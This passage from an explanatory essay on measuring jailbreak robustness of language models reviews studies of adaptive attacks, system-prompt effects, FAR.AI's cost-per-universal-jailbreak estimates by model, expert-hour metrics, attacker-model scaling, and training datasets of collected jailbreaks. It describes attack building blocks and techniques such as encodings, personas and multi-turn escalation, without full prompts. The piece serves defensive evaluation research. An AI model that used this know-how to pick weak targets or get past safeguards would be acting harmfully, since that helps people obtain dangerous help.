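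In the intrusion study, the passage of time did little harm as long as the detectors had been trained on every type of attack. The researchers trained the two detectors on the earliest 70% of each type and tested them on the latest 30%. The detectors caught 99.5% and 99.8% of the attacks, almost as many as under a random split. When the researchers also removed a whole type from training, the detectors caught only 69.6% and 37.2% of that type.

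A safeguard can score well on a replay test because it generalises well or because no new techniques appeared during the test period. To measure how it handles bursts, a tester would have to score the first days after each new technique separately. That requires a dated record of techniques, and hardly any such record exists for the period after 2023.

### An adaptive attacker

The attacks in all these tests come from people who weren't trying to beat the particular safeguard being tested. An adaptive attacker studies the safeguard and keeps changing the attack until it works, so the unseen attack is one designed for that safeguard. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences this way. Its attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority.

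An adaptive attack proves that a weakness exists if it succeeds, but proves much less if it fails, because someone with more time, skill or access might have succeeded. A failed attack therefore means little unless the tester also reports how hard the attacker tried.

Adaptive tests don't replace tests on held-out attack families. The intrusion detectors scored 99.8% for robustness against small deliberate changes to known attacks, but missed 24% and 60% of attacks of an unfamiliar type. Conversely, Fomin warns that a detector that does well on leave-one-dataset-out tests may still fail against someone deliberately trying to evade it.

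### The same attack in a different context

A safeguard can also fail against an attack it withstood in testing if the context changes. Companies that build products on a language model usually give it a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the user's first message. Most jailbreak tests omit the system prompt or use one default. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) changed only the system prompt and measured the effect on the attack success rate.

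They used seven open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Vicuna families, three automated attack methods and 50 harmful requests. For each request, they first generated an attack on the model in its default state. Then they sent the same attack under five other system prompts, each giving the model a personality based on one of the "Big Five" personality traits, such as openness or agreeableness. None of these prompts mentioned safety, and without an attack the models complied with none of the harmful requests in any state.

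The success rates of some attacks changed greatly with the personality described in the system prompt. One attack succeeded 2% of the time on Llama-2-7B by default and 58% of the time when the prompt described a conscientious personality. Another succeeded 54% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B by default but only 2% with an agreeable personality. No trait reliably raised or lowered success rates. The conscientious personality, for example, had no effect on a different attack on Llama-2-7B.

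Park and colleagues report that at least one personality raised the success rate in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack. That count overstates the effect, because with only 50 requests, the highest of five results will often beat a single default by chance. In half of the 18 cases, the largest rise was only one or two requests (two to four percentage points). In seven, it was at least ten points.

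Everyday roles also had large effects. Park and colleagues repeated the attack that had succeeded 2% of the time on Llama-2-7B, this time with 15 role prompts from a public collection. The success rate ranged from 10% for an executive assistant to 86% for a creative writing coach. On the larger Llama-2-13B, where the default rate was 14%, it ranged from 4% to 64% across the roles.

The most striking result did not recur when the researchers repeated the personality test with two other sets of harmful requests. The same attack on Llama-2-7B failed every time in all six states. On Llama-2-13B, the effect recurred on one of these sets, where the attack's success rate was 27% by default and ranged from 7% to 50% across the states. The researchers scored these extra tests with a cruder automated judge, and *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes that judges may disagree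 about whether an attack succeeded. The models are also small and old, and the tests included no external classifiers. I would not use the numbers to predict how much a current commercial system would change, but they are a good reason to repeat a test under several system prompts.

### Why an average misleads

Suppose each jailbreak attempt independently has a 1% chance of success. Someone who makes 100 attempts then has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. That success doesn't raise anyone else's chance above 1% per attempt.

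Now suppose there are 100 techniques, of which one always works and 99 never do. A tester who tries each technique equally often measures the same 1% success rate. But once somebody finds and shares the technique that works, every attempt that uses it succeeds. A single discovery can defeat the safeguard in this case but not in the first, and the average doesn't show the difference.

Real attacks can come close to this all-or-nothing pattern. Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK on 12 families of published jailbreaks, with the threshold reset on real users' prompts to allow about 5% false positives. On Llama 3, it caught 74.2% on average across the families, but only 0.2% of one family, which adds a suffix to the harmful request. The AUC for that family was still 0.918, because its prompts scored higher than most harmless prompts even though almost all stayed below the threshold. On Llama 2,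 loosening the threshold slightly raised false positives from 5.4% to 7.6% and detection of the same family from 11.4% to 100%.

Tehabsim and colleagues then replaced 200 of MTK's malicious reference prompts with prompts that resembled the missed family. On Llama 3, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other 11 fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. Testing only the targeted family would have missed that drop. On Mistral, the same change reduced detection from 43.8% to 32.4% for the targeted family and from 47.2% to 9.5% for the others. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting detection separately for each family, at a false-positive rate of 1%. At that stricter rate, none of the four detectors they tested that read a model's internal signals averaged more than 41.6% detection across the families on any model.

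Clustering also means that a large test may provide little evidence. If a safeguard blocks all of 1,000 independent attempts, a tester can be 95% confident that the true success rate of attacks is below about 0.3%, because at that rate the chance of seeing no successes is 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. But suppose the 1,000 prompts are 100 variants each of ten techniques, and variants of the same technique always succeed or fail together. The tester then has only ten independent observations. Since 0.74¹⁰ is also about 5%, the tester can be 95% confident only that no more than about 26% of techniques work. Adding another thousand variants of the same ten techniques wouldn't lower that limit, while testing 20 more techniques with one prompt each would lower it to about 10% if the safeguard blocked them all. The calculation also assumes that the tested techniques are a random sample of those attackers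 will use, but testers can't sample techniques that don't exist yet.

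## What does it cost an attacker to find a new jailbreak?

If a safeguard blocks all 1,000 attacks in a test, its developer still doesn't know whether a determined person would need an afternoon or a year to find one that works. Some evaluators therefore also estimate how much money or how many hours of expert time an attacker would need to find the first universal jailbreak.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The effort this took varied from minutes to hours, a difference that a yes-or-no test would have missed.

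### How FAR.AI searched

FAR.AI published the most detailed estimate in July 2026. Its methodology report, *AI Security Leaderboard*, describes 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online communities. Twenty-three carry the harmful request, 21 strengthen the attack, 17 change its form, for instance by encoding it, and 6 are fixed follow-up messages. The blocks combine into more than 100 million valid variants. FAR.AI wrote its own versions of the public prompts because it expects that providers have patched the exact wording of popular ones.

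FAR.AI drew 1,000 jailbreak variants at random, and one experienced red-teamer built another 500 from components that tend to work. The targets were four flagship models with their providers' safeguards in place. FAR.AI used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

Trying every variant with every request on every model would have taken more than two million queries, so FAR.AI tested in stages. A variant first had to work on at least 4 of 8 requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 others. FAR.AI tested only the variants that passed both stages on all 72 requests, and counted those that succeeded on three quarters as universal for that model and domain. The first stage takes few queries and discards most ineffective variants. A variant that works on 10% of requests would pass it about once in 200 tries, while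 one that works on 80% would pass 99% of the time.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided variants | Average cost per jailbreak found at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | none found |

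The raw counts understate how much expertise helped, because the expert pool was half the size of the random pool. On Grok, 77% of variants in the expert pool were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% in the random pool. On Gemini, the shares were 46% and 2%.

### What the dollar figures mean

The $58 is the total cost of the random search on Grok divided by the 63 jailbreaks it found, which implies a total of about $3,700. But an attacker may need only one jailbreak. FAR.AI therefore also estimated the cost for someone who tries variants in random order and stops at the first one that proves universal. This estimate multiplies four quantities:

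cost = price per query × queries per variant × variants tried before a success × correction for near-duplicates

This attacker tries each variant on 8 requests, then extends the test to 103 for the promising ones. A variant that works 85% of the time has an 80% chance of passing the longer test, and one that works 75% of the time has a 5% chance. Finding a first universal jailbreak costs an estimated $102 to $206 on Grok and $307 to $581 on Gemini, depending on the domain. These ranges exclude biology, where no universal jailbreak was found on either model. Skipping the 8-request screen would make the search roughly five to eleven times as expensive.

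The two methods give different results for where Grok is weakest. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch post, lists cyber as the weakest domain, at an average of $24 per jailbreak. In the estimate for a first jailbreak, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok failed. The ranking of the models did not change when FAR.AI varied its assumptions. Grok was still cheaper to break than Gemini, and the other two models were still unbroken.

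Both methods count only the provider's charges for queries. They leave out the attacker's time, the work of building FAR.AI's tools and the risk that the provider bans the account.

### Ten jailbreaks or one?

Ten working jailbreaks may be ten separate ideas or ten versions of the same one. To tell these cases apart, FAR.AI measures the overlap between each pair of variants. Ignoring building blocks that appear in every variant, it divides the number of blocks the pair shares by the number of distinct blocks across both. If one variant uses blocks A, B and C and another uses B, C and D, they share two of four blocks, so the overlap is 0.5.

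These overlaps determine the effective number of distinct jailbreaks. For *n* equally successful variants with the same overlap *r* between every pair, FAR.AI's formula reduces to

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Ten variants count as ten if they have no overlap, as one if they are identical, and as about 1.8 if their overlap is 0.5. FAR.AI then multiplies the estimated cost by the number of variants, *n*, divided by this effective number. With an overlap of 0.5, the multiplier is 5.5.

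FAR.AI reasons that variants of a single idea are harder to find than the same number of unrelated jailbreaks. That is doubtful for the attacker it describes, because someone who draws at random from a fixed pool will, on average, find one of ten near-copies as quickly as one of ten unrelated jailbreaks. The overlap matters more to the developer, since one fix might stop all ten near-copies.

### Pricing a jailbreak that nobody found

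FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it couldn't calculate an average cost per jailbreak. Instead, it estimated how common they could be if its search had missed them all. After 1,000 failures, for example, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of the variants in the pool were universal jailbreaks, so an attacker would have to try at least 333 on average to find one. FAR.AI multiplied its minimum number of variants by the cost of testing each one to get a lower bound of about $14,200.

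This figure is a lower bound on the average cost of finding a jailbreak, so some attackers will spend less. If 0.3% of variants worked, an attacker would have about a 63% chance of finding one within the first 333 tried. FAR.AI therefore overstates the result when it says that an attacker would have to spend at least this much if a jailbreak exists.

The bound also can't be used to rank the models that held, because it is the same $14,200 for all 12 combinations of model and domain in which FAR.AI found nothing, including Grok in biology. It would rise if FAR.AI tested more variants without success, even if the safeguards stayed the same. It also applies only to random search. Judging by the results on Grok and Gemini, an expert could need far fewer attempts.

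### Errors by the judge

An automated judge decided whether each answer gave the attacker real help, which meant complying with the request, staying on topic and containing at least half of the harmful details on a prepared list. FAR.AI's red-teamers checked 600 answers by hand and re-examined every disagreement. The judge had wrongly counted 2.3% of the harmless answers as jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks.

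That second error matters because the threshold is 75%. If the judge missed 23.6% of successes at random, a perfect jailbreak would score only about 76% and could easily fail. In biology, where the judge missed a third, it would score about 67% on average and usually fail. The misses can't be entirely random, since hundreds of jailbreaks passed. The judge presumably catches detailed, fully compliant answers more often than borderline ones. Even so, the jailbreak counts are probably too low, especially in biology. The judge missed only 11% in cyber, which may partly explain why Grok looked so weak there.

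FAR.AI argues that these errors don't change the comparison between models. That seems right for Grok and Gemini, where the judge missed similar shares of the real jailbreaks. The share it missed for Claude and GPT is unknown, because none of the 200 hand-checked answers from earlier versions of these two models counted as a real jailbreak after review.

### The attacks FAR.AI left out

FAR.AI excluded adaptive methods because they were too expensive to run across so many variants and requests. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* reports that Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, said the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. The omission matters most for the two models that withstood the fixed attacks, because FAR.AI notes that adaptive methods can be particularly effective where fixed attacks stop working.

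Tests by the network company Cisco suggest how much more often attackers can succeed when they adapt. Cisco attacked 15 closed models with single messages and with conversations in which the attacker could rephrase and escalate, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). Between single messages and conversations, the success rate rose from a low single-digit percentage to nearly 25% against OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and from similar levels to between 11% and 16% against Anthropic's Claude models. Some of this increase may come from having several chances in each conversation, and Amazon's three Nova models resisted conversations better than single messages. Cisco tested older models than FAR.AI did and didn't measure cost, but its results show that a low success rate for single messages doesn't guarantee that a persistent attacker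 will have trouble.

### The same weak spots, except in biology

The random and expert-guided attacks tended to succeed against the same models in the same domains. FAR.AI ranked the ten combinations of model and domain for Grok and Gemini twice, once by the average success rate of the random attacks and once by that of the expert-guided attacks. The rank correlation was 0.93, where 1 would mean identical order. FAR.AI concludes that the expert exploited weaknesses that random search had already exposed rather than finding different ones.

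If so, a developer could use low-effort random tests to decide which domains to defend first. But the comparison has only ten pairs, from two models. The expert also used the same building blocks as the random search and drew just as evenly on the 23 core strategies, so we would expect similar results. An expert free to invent a new mechanism might have found a weakness elsewhere.

The biology results show what a targeted defence might achieve. Expert-guided variants produced ten universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 but none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. The judge's errors can't easily explain the drop in biology, because FAR.AI used the same judge for both versions.

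FAR.AI didn't test what caused the improvement, but filtering is a plausible explanation. When FAR.AI sent plain harmful requests without any jailbreak, Grok 4.5's service rejected more than 80% of those in biology before the model answered, but none in explosives or cyber. Gemini rejected at least 97% in biology and less than 3% in every other domain. These filters can't be the only effective defence, though. GPT-5.6 Sol's service rejected less than 3% of plain chemical requests before the model answered, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in that domain either.

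Prices like these can go out of date with the next version of a model. *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap, Security Is Not* (F5, 2026) also ranks Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last among the new entries in the software company's August 2026 security index. A later edition of the index, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, ranks Grok 4.7 third overall.

### Counting expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its own specialists need to develop a universal jailbreak. In one comparison, it tested two models released six months apart on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known attack that succeeded on 98% of the requests. The second took more than seven hours, which the institute reports as a roughly 40-fold rise, and required a new attack that succeeded on 89%.

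The comparison shows that the second model was harder to break, but the 40-fold figure compares the time spent inventing a jailbreak with the 10 minutes spent finding and applying one that somebody else had already invented. Nobody reports how long the earlier jailbreak took to invent. If it took three hours, the time needed to invent a jailbreak would have only slightly more than doubled.

Another bias has the opposite effect, because the testers keep improving. A more skilled team needs less time to break the same model, which hides some of the improvement in safeguards. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who works on the institute's red team, calls the time needed a "pretty rough metric" and says the team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defences improve. The institute expects a novice would need far longer than its experts.

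The effort also varies greatly among recent systems. Davies gives about 30 minutes to jailbreak one provider's model and five hours for another's. On a single model, finding a jailbreak took about five hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The institute needed about 20 minutes for a model with open weights, whose users can remove the safeguards themselves. These are single comparisons by one team, so the exact ratios are not reliable, but FAR.AI also found that biology defences were strong.

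The institute attributes the differences mostly to how much effort companies put into safeguards. More capable models were only slightly harder to break in a public competition to attack AI agents, where a model's score on a science test explained about 10% of the variation in robustness.

### When the attacker is another model

A larger experiment seems to contradict this. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models attack one another in more than 600 pairings and found that success depended heavily on the difference in capability between attacker and target. The paper's first version, *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, reported the same pattern from more than 500 pairings and two attack methods.

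The researchers fine-tuned 22 open models so that they would no longer refuse to write attacks. These models then used four automated methods to attack 29 targets, with up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. A request counted as a success if any attempt worked. For each pair of attacker and target, the researchers kept the result of the best method.

They measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects. To compare scores, they used the logit, logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. If the attacker scores *a* and the target scores *t*, the capability gap is

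δ = logit(*a*) − logit(*t*)

and the typical curve across targets is

logit(success rate) = 1.73δ − 0.79

When the two models are equally capable, δ is 0 and the predicted success rate is 31%. The strongest attacker in the study scored about 62%. Its predicted success rate is 68% against a target that scores 40%, but only 9% against one that scores 80%.

The curve also predicts that if a new open model scored 80%, attackers who switched to it from the 62% model would raise their success rate against the 80% target from 9% to 31%, even though the target had not changed. Every deployed system would face the stronger attacker at the same time, which is one way a burst could start. Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting existing systems whenever a much stronger open model comes out.

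Four early Llama models don't fit the typical curve, and the researchers excluded them when calculating it. These models resisted attackers far more capable than themselves, perhaps because Meta trained them to refuse very readily or trained one of them against attacks. If so, heavy safety training can outweigh a capability gap, which agrees with the institute's emphasis on effort.

The rest of the disagreement may come from who was attacking. In the scaling study, the strongest closed targets all outscored every attacker, while the institute's data come from human competitors, who invent new approaches and learn from one another. Panfilov and colleagues extend their curve to people by treating a human red-teamer as a model with a multiple-choice score of 89.8%. Against a target that scores 95%, the predicted success rate is about 11%. That forecast deserves little weight, since such scores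 are a poor measure of a person's skill at jailbreaking and the four automated methods don't cover everything people try. FAR.AI's results also fit the forecast poorly, because fixed prompts with no intelligent attacker behind them broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are both highly capable.

### Finding a jailbreak and copying one

A high search cost doesn't protect a model from copycats once a jailbreak is published. If one attacker spends $14,200 to find it, the next thousand users pay only for their own queries. Tom's Hardware reports that the Frontier Model Forum's draft rating scale scores how easy a jailbreak is to discover separately from how easy it is to deploy. The institute's 10-minute break shows how little time copying can take, at least for an expert.

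Copying a jailbreak can still take some work, because a provider may block the exact prompt and later users then have to rebuild the same mechanism in different words. FAR.AI did this for most of its building blocks, and wrote in its launch post that a person could find the public ingredients of some working jailbreaks in about fifteen minutes of searching. Attackers can also take their requests to whichever model is easiest to break, so strong safeguards at one company do little to stop someone willing to use another company's model.

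Published jailbreaks also make new ones easier to find, because attackers learn from them which components work. FAR.AI's random search tried about 16 variants for each universal jailbreak it found on Grok, while the expert, who already knew which components tend to work, needed about 1.3.

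## How much protection comes from collecting known attacks?

Published jailbreaks show attackers which components work, but developers can read them too. A developer who trains a model on every known jailbreak can expect to stop most repeats. It is much harder to determine coverage, the share of next month's attacks that will use a technique already in the collection.

### Where the attacks come from

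The most natural source of known attacks is a chatbot's own traffic, since users try jailbreaks without anyone asking them to. Logs record what people really do, but the developer has to find the jailbreaks among many ordinary messages and will miss those that don't look harmful.

Developers also hire people to attack a model. For HH-RLHF, an early public dataset, crowdworkers talked with a model and tried to draw harmful answers out of it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, what red-teaming finds can depend on who is on the red team, what instructions they get, how many rounds of attacks they run and what access the model has to tools, and red-teaming may miss important classes of risk. Bug bounties widen the search by paying outsiders for jailbreaks that work. Automated generation is the easiest method to scale, because a language model can write thousands of attacks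 in one run.

Developers can use part of a collection of known attacks for training and part for testing, as long as they keep the two separate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a tester needs 299 independent prompts without a failure to be reasonably sure that the failure rate is below 1%. Being equally sure that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 prompts. The test prompts must also resemble what users will send, and old attacks may no longer do so once new techniques arrive.

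### Mining user conversations

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) shows what chat logs can yield, although the models in it are now old. The researchers searched two public sets of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, for single-message conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged. They sent those prompts to a lightly safety-trained model and kept the 16,854 that drew harmful answers.

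Researchers read about 200 of the collected jailbreak prompts and defined 35 techniques. GPT-4 labelled the rest, adding a definition whenever it found a technique not on the list. It recorded 105,438 uses of techniques, or about six per prompt. Grouping similar definitions left 5,688 clusters, which are much narrower than a category like "role-play". One cluster, for example, is opening with a content warning.

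The two sets of logs shared few clusters. LMSYS-Chat-1M produced 2,526 and WildChat 3,903, which add up to about 740 more than the combined total. If the grouping worked the same way each time, about 740 clusters appeared in both sets, so a developer who had mined only LMSYS-Chat-1M would have found about a fifth of the clusters in WildChat. Those clusters could cover more than a fifth of the attacks, because they are probably the most common ones.

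The researchers then had language models apply two to seven randomly chosen techniques to new harmful requests. The resulting dataset, WildJailbreak, pairs 262,000 prompts with suitable answers. It contains plain harmful requests, disguised harmful requests, and harmless prompts that resemble each kind. To compare different safety data, the researchers fine-tuned versions of a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters. Each version combined its own safety data with 300,000 general examples, from which they had removed all refusals. They tested each version on attacks held out from WildJailbreak and on jailbreaks collected by Shen and colleagues.

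| Safety data added | Success of held-out WildJailbreak attacks | Success of Shen and colleagues' jailbreaks | Refusals of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| Older public data, including Shen and colleagues' jailbreaks | 67.7% | 27.3% | 0.4% |
| WildJailbreak | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |
| WildJailbreak, harmful prompts only | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |

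The full dataset clearly helped, but jailbreaks collected by Shen and colleagues still succeeded 14.0% of the time, about eight times as often as WildJailbreak's own attacks (1.7%), which were built by the same process and from the same techniques as the training data. Novel techniques may succeed more than 14.0% of the time, because Shen and colleagues also collected their jailbreaks from real users in 2023, and the two collections probably share many techniques.

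Training on the older data, which included Shen and colleagues' jailbreaks, reduced the success of those jailbreaks by more than half but hardly affected WildJailbreak's attacks. Training on WildJailbreak gave better protection even against Shen and colleagues' jailbreaks. Variety may not be the whole reason, since the researchers suspect that the answers in the older data were poor examples to imitate.

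The last row shows why a collection of attacks needs harmless lookalikes. When trained without them, the model refused more than half of the harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. It also did worse against the outside jailbreaks, perhaps because it had learned to recognise the style of WildJailbreak's prompts rather than harmful requests.

Training on the full dataset had little effect on the model's general abilities. Compared with the version trained without safety data, it scored 7.7% higher on one test of conversation and 1.7% lower on another. In a separate experiment on dataset size, 2,000 safety examples already made a large difference, but it took up to 60,000 for the model to respond appropriately more than 95% of the time.

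### More variety in the same number of examples

WildJailbreak is both large and varied, so its results don't show how much variety contributes. *TRIDENT* (Wu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compares datasets of equal size. It distinguishes diversity of wording, harmful intent and jailbreak technique, and introduces a dataset built to increase all three.

An uncensored language model generates scenarios for 14 kinds of harm, creates characters from those scenarios and writes harmful questions in the characters' voices. The pipeline disguises each question with six published jailbreak methods, including ciphers, rarely used languages and personas. If a disguised version gets past Llama-3.1-8B's safeguards, that version replaces the plain question. The dataset has 18,773 prompts, each with a safe answer.

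Wu and colleagues measure the diversity of intent by sorting the undisguised questions into 100 categories and calculating the entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of questions in category *i*. Entropy is highest when all categories are equally common. It is easier to interpret as 2ᴴ, the number of equally common categories that would give the same entropy. For TRIDENT, *H* is 6.21, equivalent to about 74 categories. The six older datasets score between 5.08 and 5.56, equivalent to 34 to 47.

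To compare the datasets as training material, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 3,000 examples from each and ran seven benchmarks. An attack counted as successful only if an automated judge gave the answer the highest harm score. Averaged over the benchmarks, attacks succeeded 38% of the time before this training, 10.4% after training on WildJailbreak and 7.3% after training on TRIDENT. The TRIDENT rate is about 30% lower than the WildJailbreak rate, although Wu and colleagues report a 20% improvement over the best older dataset.

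On three of the seven benchmarks, at least one older dataset did slightly better than TRIDENT. Even on attacks from TRIDENT itself, the success rate was only slightly lower after training on TRIDENT (18%) than after training on WildJailbreak (21%). The comparison also used only about 1% of WildJailbreak, so it can't show which full dataset protects better.

In a smaller experiment, Wu and colleagues isolated the effect of technique by disguising one set of harmful requests in different ways for training. Training on a single rewording method cut the success rate of attacks using that method from 41% to 12%, but it gave no protection against attacks that used a persona, whose success rate rose from 44% to 49%. Training on all six methods cut the rates to 3% for the rewording attacks and 9% for the persona attacks.

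Training on the six methods also helped against jailbreaks from outside the collection. On Shen and colleagues' set of jailbreaks, the attack success rate fell from 49% to 30% after training on the rewording method and to 20% after training on all six. On another benchmark, it fell from 45% to 28% and 19%, respectively. So training on varied attacks gives some protection against techniques outside the collection, at least when they have something in common with those in it. Wu and colleagues still expect new methods to fall outside their dataset.

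### Coverage of harms or coverage of techniques

Researchers define "coverage" in several ways. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as how many of six threat categories an attack program triggers. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses 14 policies, each describing a kind of prohibited content. An attack program covers a policy if more than 10% of its prompts succeed after near-copies are removed.

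Both definitions measure how many kinds of harm the attacks reach. An attack program could cover all 14 policies with one role-play technique, and the developer would still know nothing about attacks that use encodings. A high score also means the model is more vulnerable, whereas high coverage in the sense of known techniques helps its developer.

Hu and colleagues gave a language model only the text of a policy and had it write 20,000 prompts. They sent each prompt to Llama-3.1-8B five times and counted it as a success only if all five answers were harmful. The attacking model covered 9 of the 14 policies, with an average success rate of 21.1%. It produced about 196 topic clusters per policy, which the study used to measure diversity.

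Two versions of the attacker model were then fine-tuned on its own successful prompts. The first, tuned only for success, covered 13 policies and succeeded 56.2% of the time, but its prompts fell into only 182 clusters. The second, trained on a more varied selection that also favoured realistic wording, covered 12 policies and succeeded 48.4% of the time, and its prompts fell into 321 clusters. A developer who collects only the most successful attacks will therefore get many similar prompts based on relatively few ideas.

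Hu and colleagues also trained the model on the attacks. After two rounds, the original attacker's success rate had fallen by about a third, from 21.1% to 13.7%. The success rate of an attacker that they retrained against each new version of the model fell by only about a fifth, from 48.4% to 39.4%.

### Estimating the chance of something new

A developer who keeps a log of attacks can estimate how likely the next one is to use a technique that isn't in the log. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

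Suppose the log contains 1,000 attacks, and 40 techniques appear in it exactly once. If we remove one attack at random and treat it as new, its technique is absent from the other 999 only if it is one of those 40. The chance of that is 40/1,000, so the Good–Turing estimate is that 4% of new attacks will use an unseen technique.

The algebra gives the same answer. Let *pₓ* be the probability that an attack uses technique *x*. The technique stays out of a log of *n* attacks with probability (1 − *pₓ*)ⁿ, so the expected chance that the next attack uses an unseen technique is

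Σ *pₓ*(1 − *pₓ*)ⁿ

Technique *x* appears exactly once with probability *n pₓ*(1 − *pₓ*)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all techniques gives the expected number that appear once. Dividing by *n* leaves

Σ *pₓ*(1 − *pₓ*)ⁿ⁻¹

which is the chance of meeting an unseen technique after *n* − 1 attacks instead of *n*. One more attack makes little difference in a long log. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, give a limit of 2/(*n* + 1) for the average error this causes, or about 0.2 percentage points here. The estimate requires no guess about how many techniques exist.

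*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) recommends the method for deciding when to release software because the method's average error is always on the cautious side. But the estimate is an upper bound only on average. In one of the paper's simulations, with 20 equally common defects and 50 reports, the average estimate was 8.1% and the average true chance was 7.7%. The estimate was at least as high as the true chance in only 57% of runs.

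They also point out that the estimate applies only to whoever produced the sample. If an automated attacker wrote the 1,000 prompts, 4% is the chance that the program's next prompt will use a new technique, which may have little to do with real users. The log must also keep duplicates. If it has only one example of each technique, the formula will put the chance of a new one at 100%. Most published datasets have had near-copies removed, which is sensible for training but makes them useless for this estimate.

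### How finely to divide techniques

Even with a proper log, the estimate depends on what counts as one technique. If the developer sorts the 1,000 attacks into the seven broad classes that Xu and colleagues use, every class may appear many times, which would make the estimate 0%. If every distinct wording counts as a technique, nearly all of them appear only once, and the estimate approaches 100%. The 4% estimate comes from a grouping somewhere between these two.

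Automatic grouping still requires somebody to choose how similar two prompts must be to share a group. When Hu and colleagues varied that setting, the number of topics changed greatly. A loose setting merged everything into one cluster, while a strict one left most prompts on their own. Their more varied attacker ranked higher at every setting, so cluster counts can still be useful for comparing two collections.

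Ideally, a developer would group two attacks together if training a safeguard to stop one also makes it stop the other. An unseen technique would then be one that the existing training doesn't help with. But this grouping differs between safeguards, and the developer can discover it only by testing.

### What a burst does to the estimate

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that future attacks come from the same mix as past ones. Suppose someone publishes a new technique on Sunday, and it makes up 30% of the following week's attacks. The 4% estimate would not have predicted this because it was based on the old mix.

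The estimated risk can even fall after the burst. If another 1,000 attacks arrive that week, 300 of them use the new technique, so it doesn't count as a technique seen once. If the log still contains 40 techniques seen once, the new estimate is 40/2,000, or 2%. That is half the earlier estimate, even though 30% of the week's attacks used a technique the developer had not seen before that week.

Collected attacks can also become a poor guide to future ones without a burst of new techniques. Once a developer trains a model on the collected attacks, attackers have a reason to switch to techniques outside the collection.

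### An attempt to apply the idea to deployed systems

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the estimate to situations that a system has met too rarely to handle reliably. They choose a minimum number of examples, τ, and define

*Bₙ*(τ) = the total probability of all situations with fewer than τ examples among *n*

With τ = 1, this is the chance of an unseen technique. A developer who thinks a model needs five examples of a technique would set τ = 5.

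Pal and colleagues tested this on data from sensors that recognise physical activities, using one dataset from an industrial partner and recordings of two people from a public benchmark. They also tested it on records of 275 hospital admissions, sorted by diagnosis. Their main finding is that in both the industrial data and the hospital records, about 95% of the probability lay in situations with fewer than five examples.

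The agreement between such different fields is less impressive than it looks, because it depends on how finely the researchers divided the sensor data. They first divided the public benchmark into 14 activities, then into 44 situations by adding the sensor's tilt, and then into 78 by adding the intensity of movement. The blind spot grew each time, although the data stayed the same.

The experiments also don't test the Good–Turing estimate. In them, Pal and colleagues set the probability of each situation equal to its share of the sample. A situation that never appears therefore has a probability of zero, so *Bₙ*(1) is always zero. The experiments include no language models, jailbreaks or people who change tactics to get past a system. The theory, like Good–Turing, assumes that every new case comes from the same mix as the old ones.

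The paper's breakdown of accuracy is still useful. Applied to jailbreaks, it becomes

success rate = (1 − *u*) × success of known techniques + *u* × success of new techniques

where *u* is the share of attacks that use new techniques. As a rough illustration, take WildJailbreak's 1.7% for known techniques and 14.0%, its result on outside jailbreaks, for new ones. If *u* is 4%, the overall success rate is 2.2%. In a burst that raises *u* to 30%, it is 5.4%. If the training gave no protection at all against the new technique, and it succeeded 66% of the time, as Shen and colleagues' jailbreaks did on the model without safety data, the rate in the burst would be 21%.

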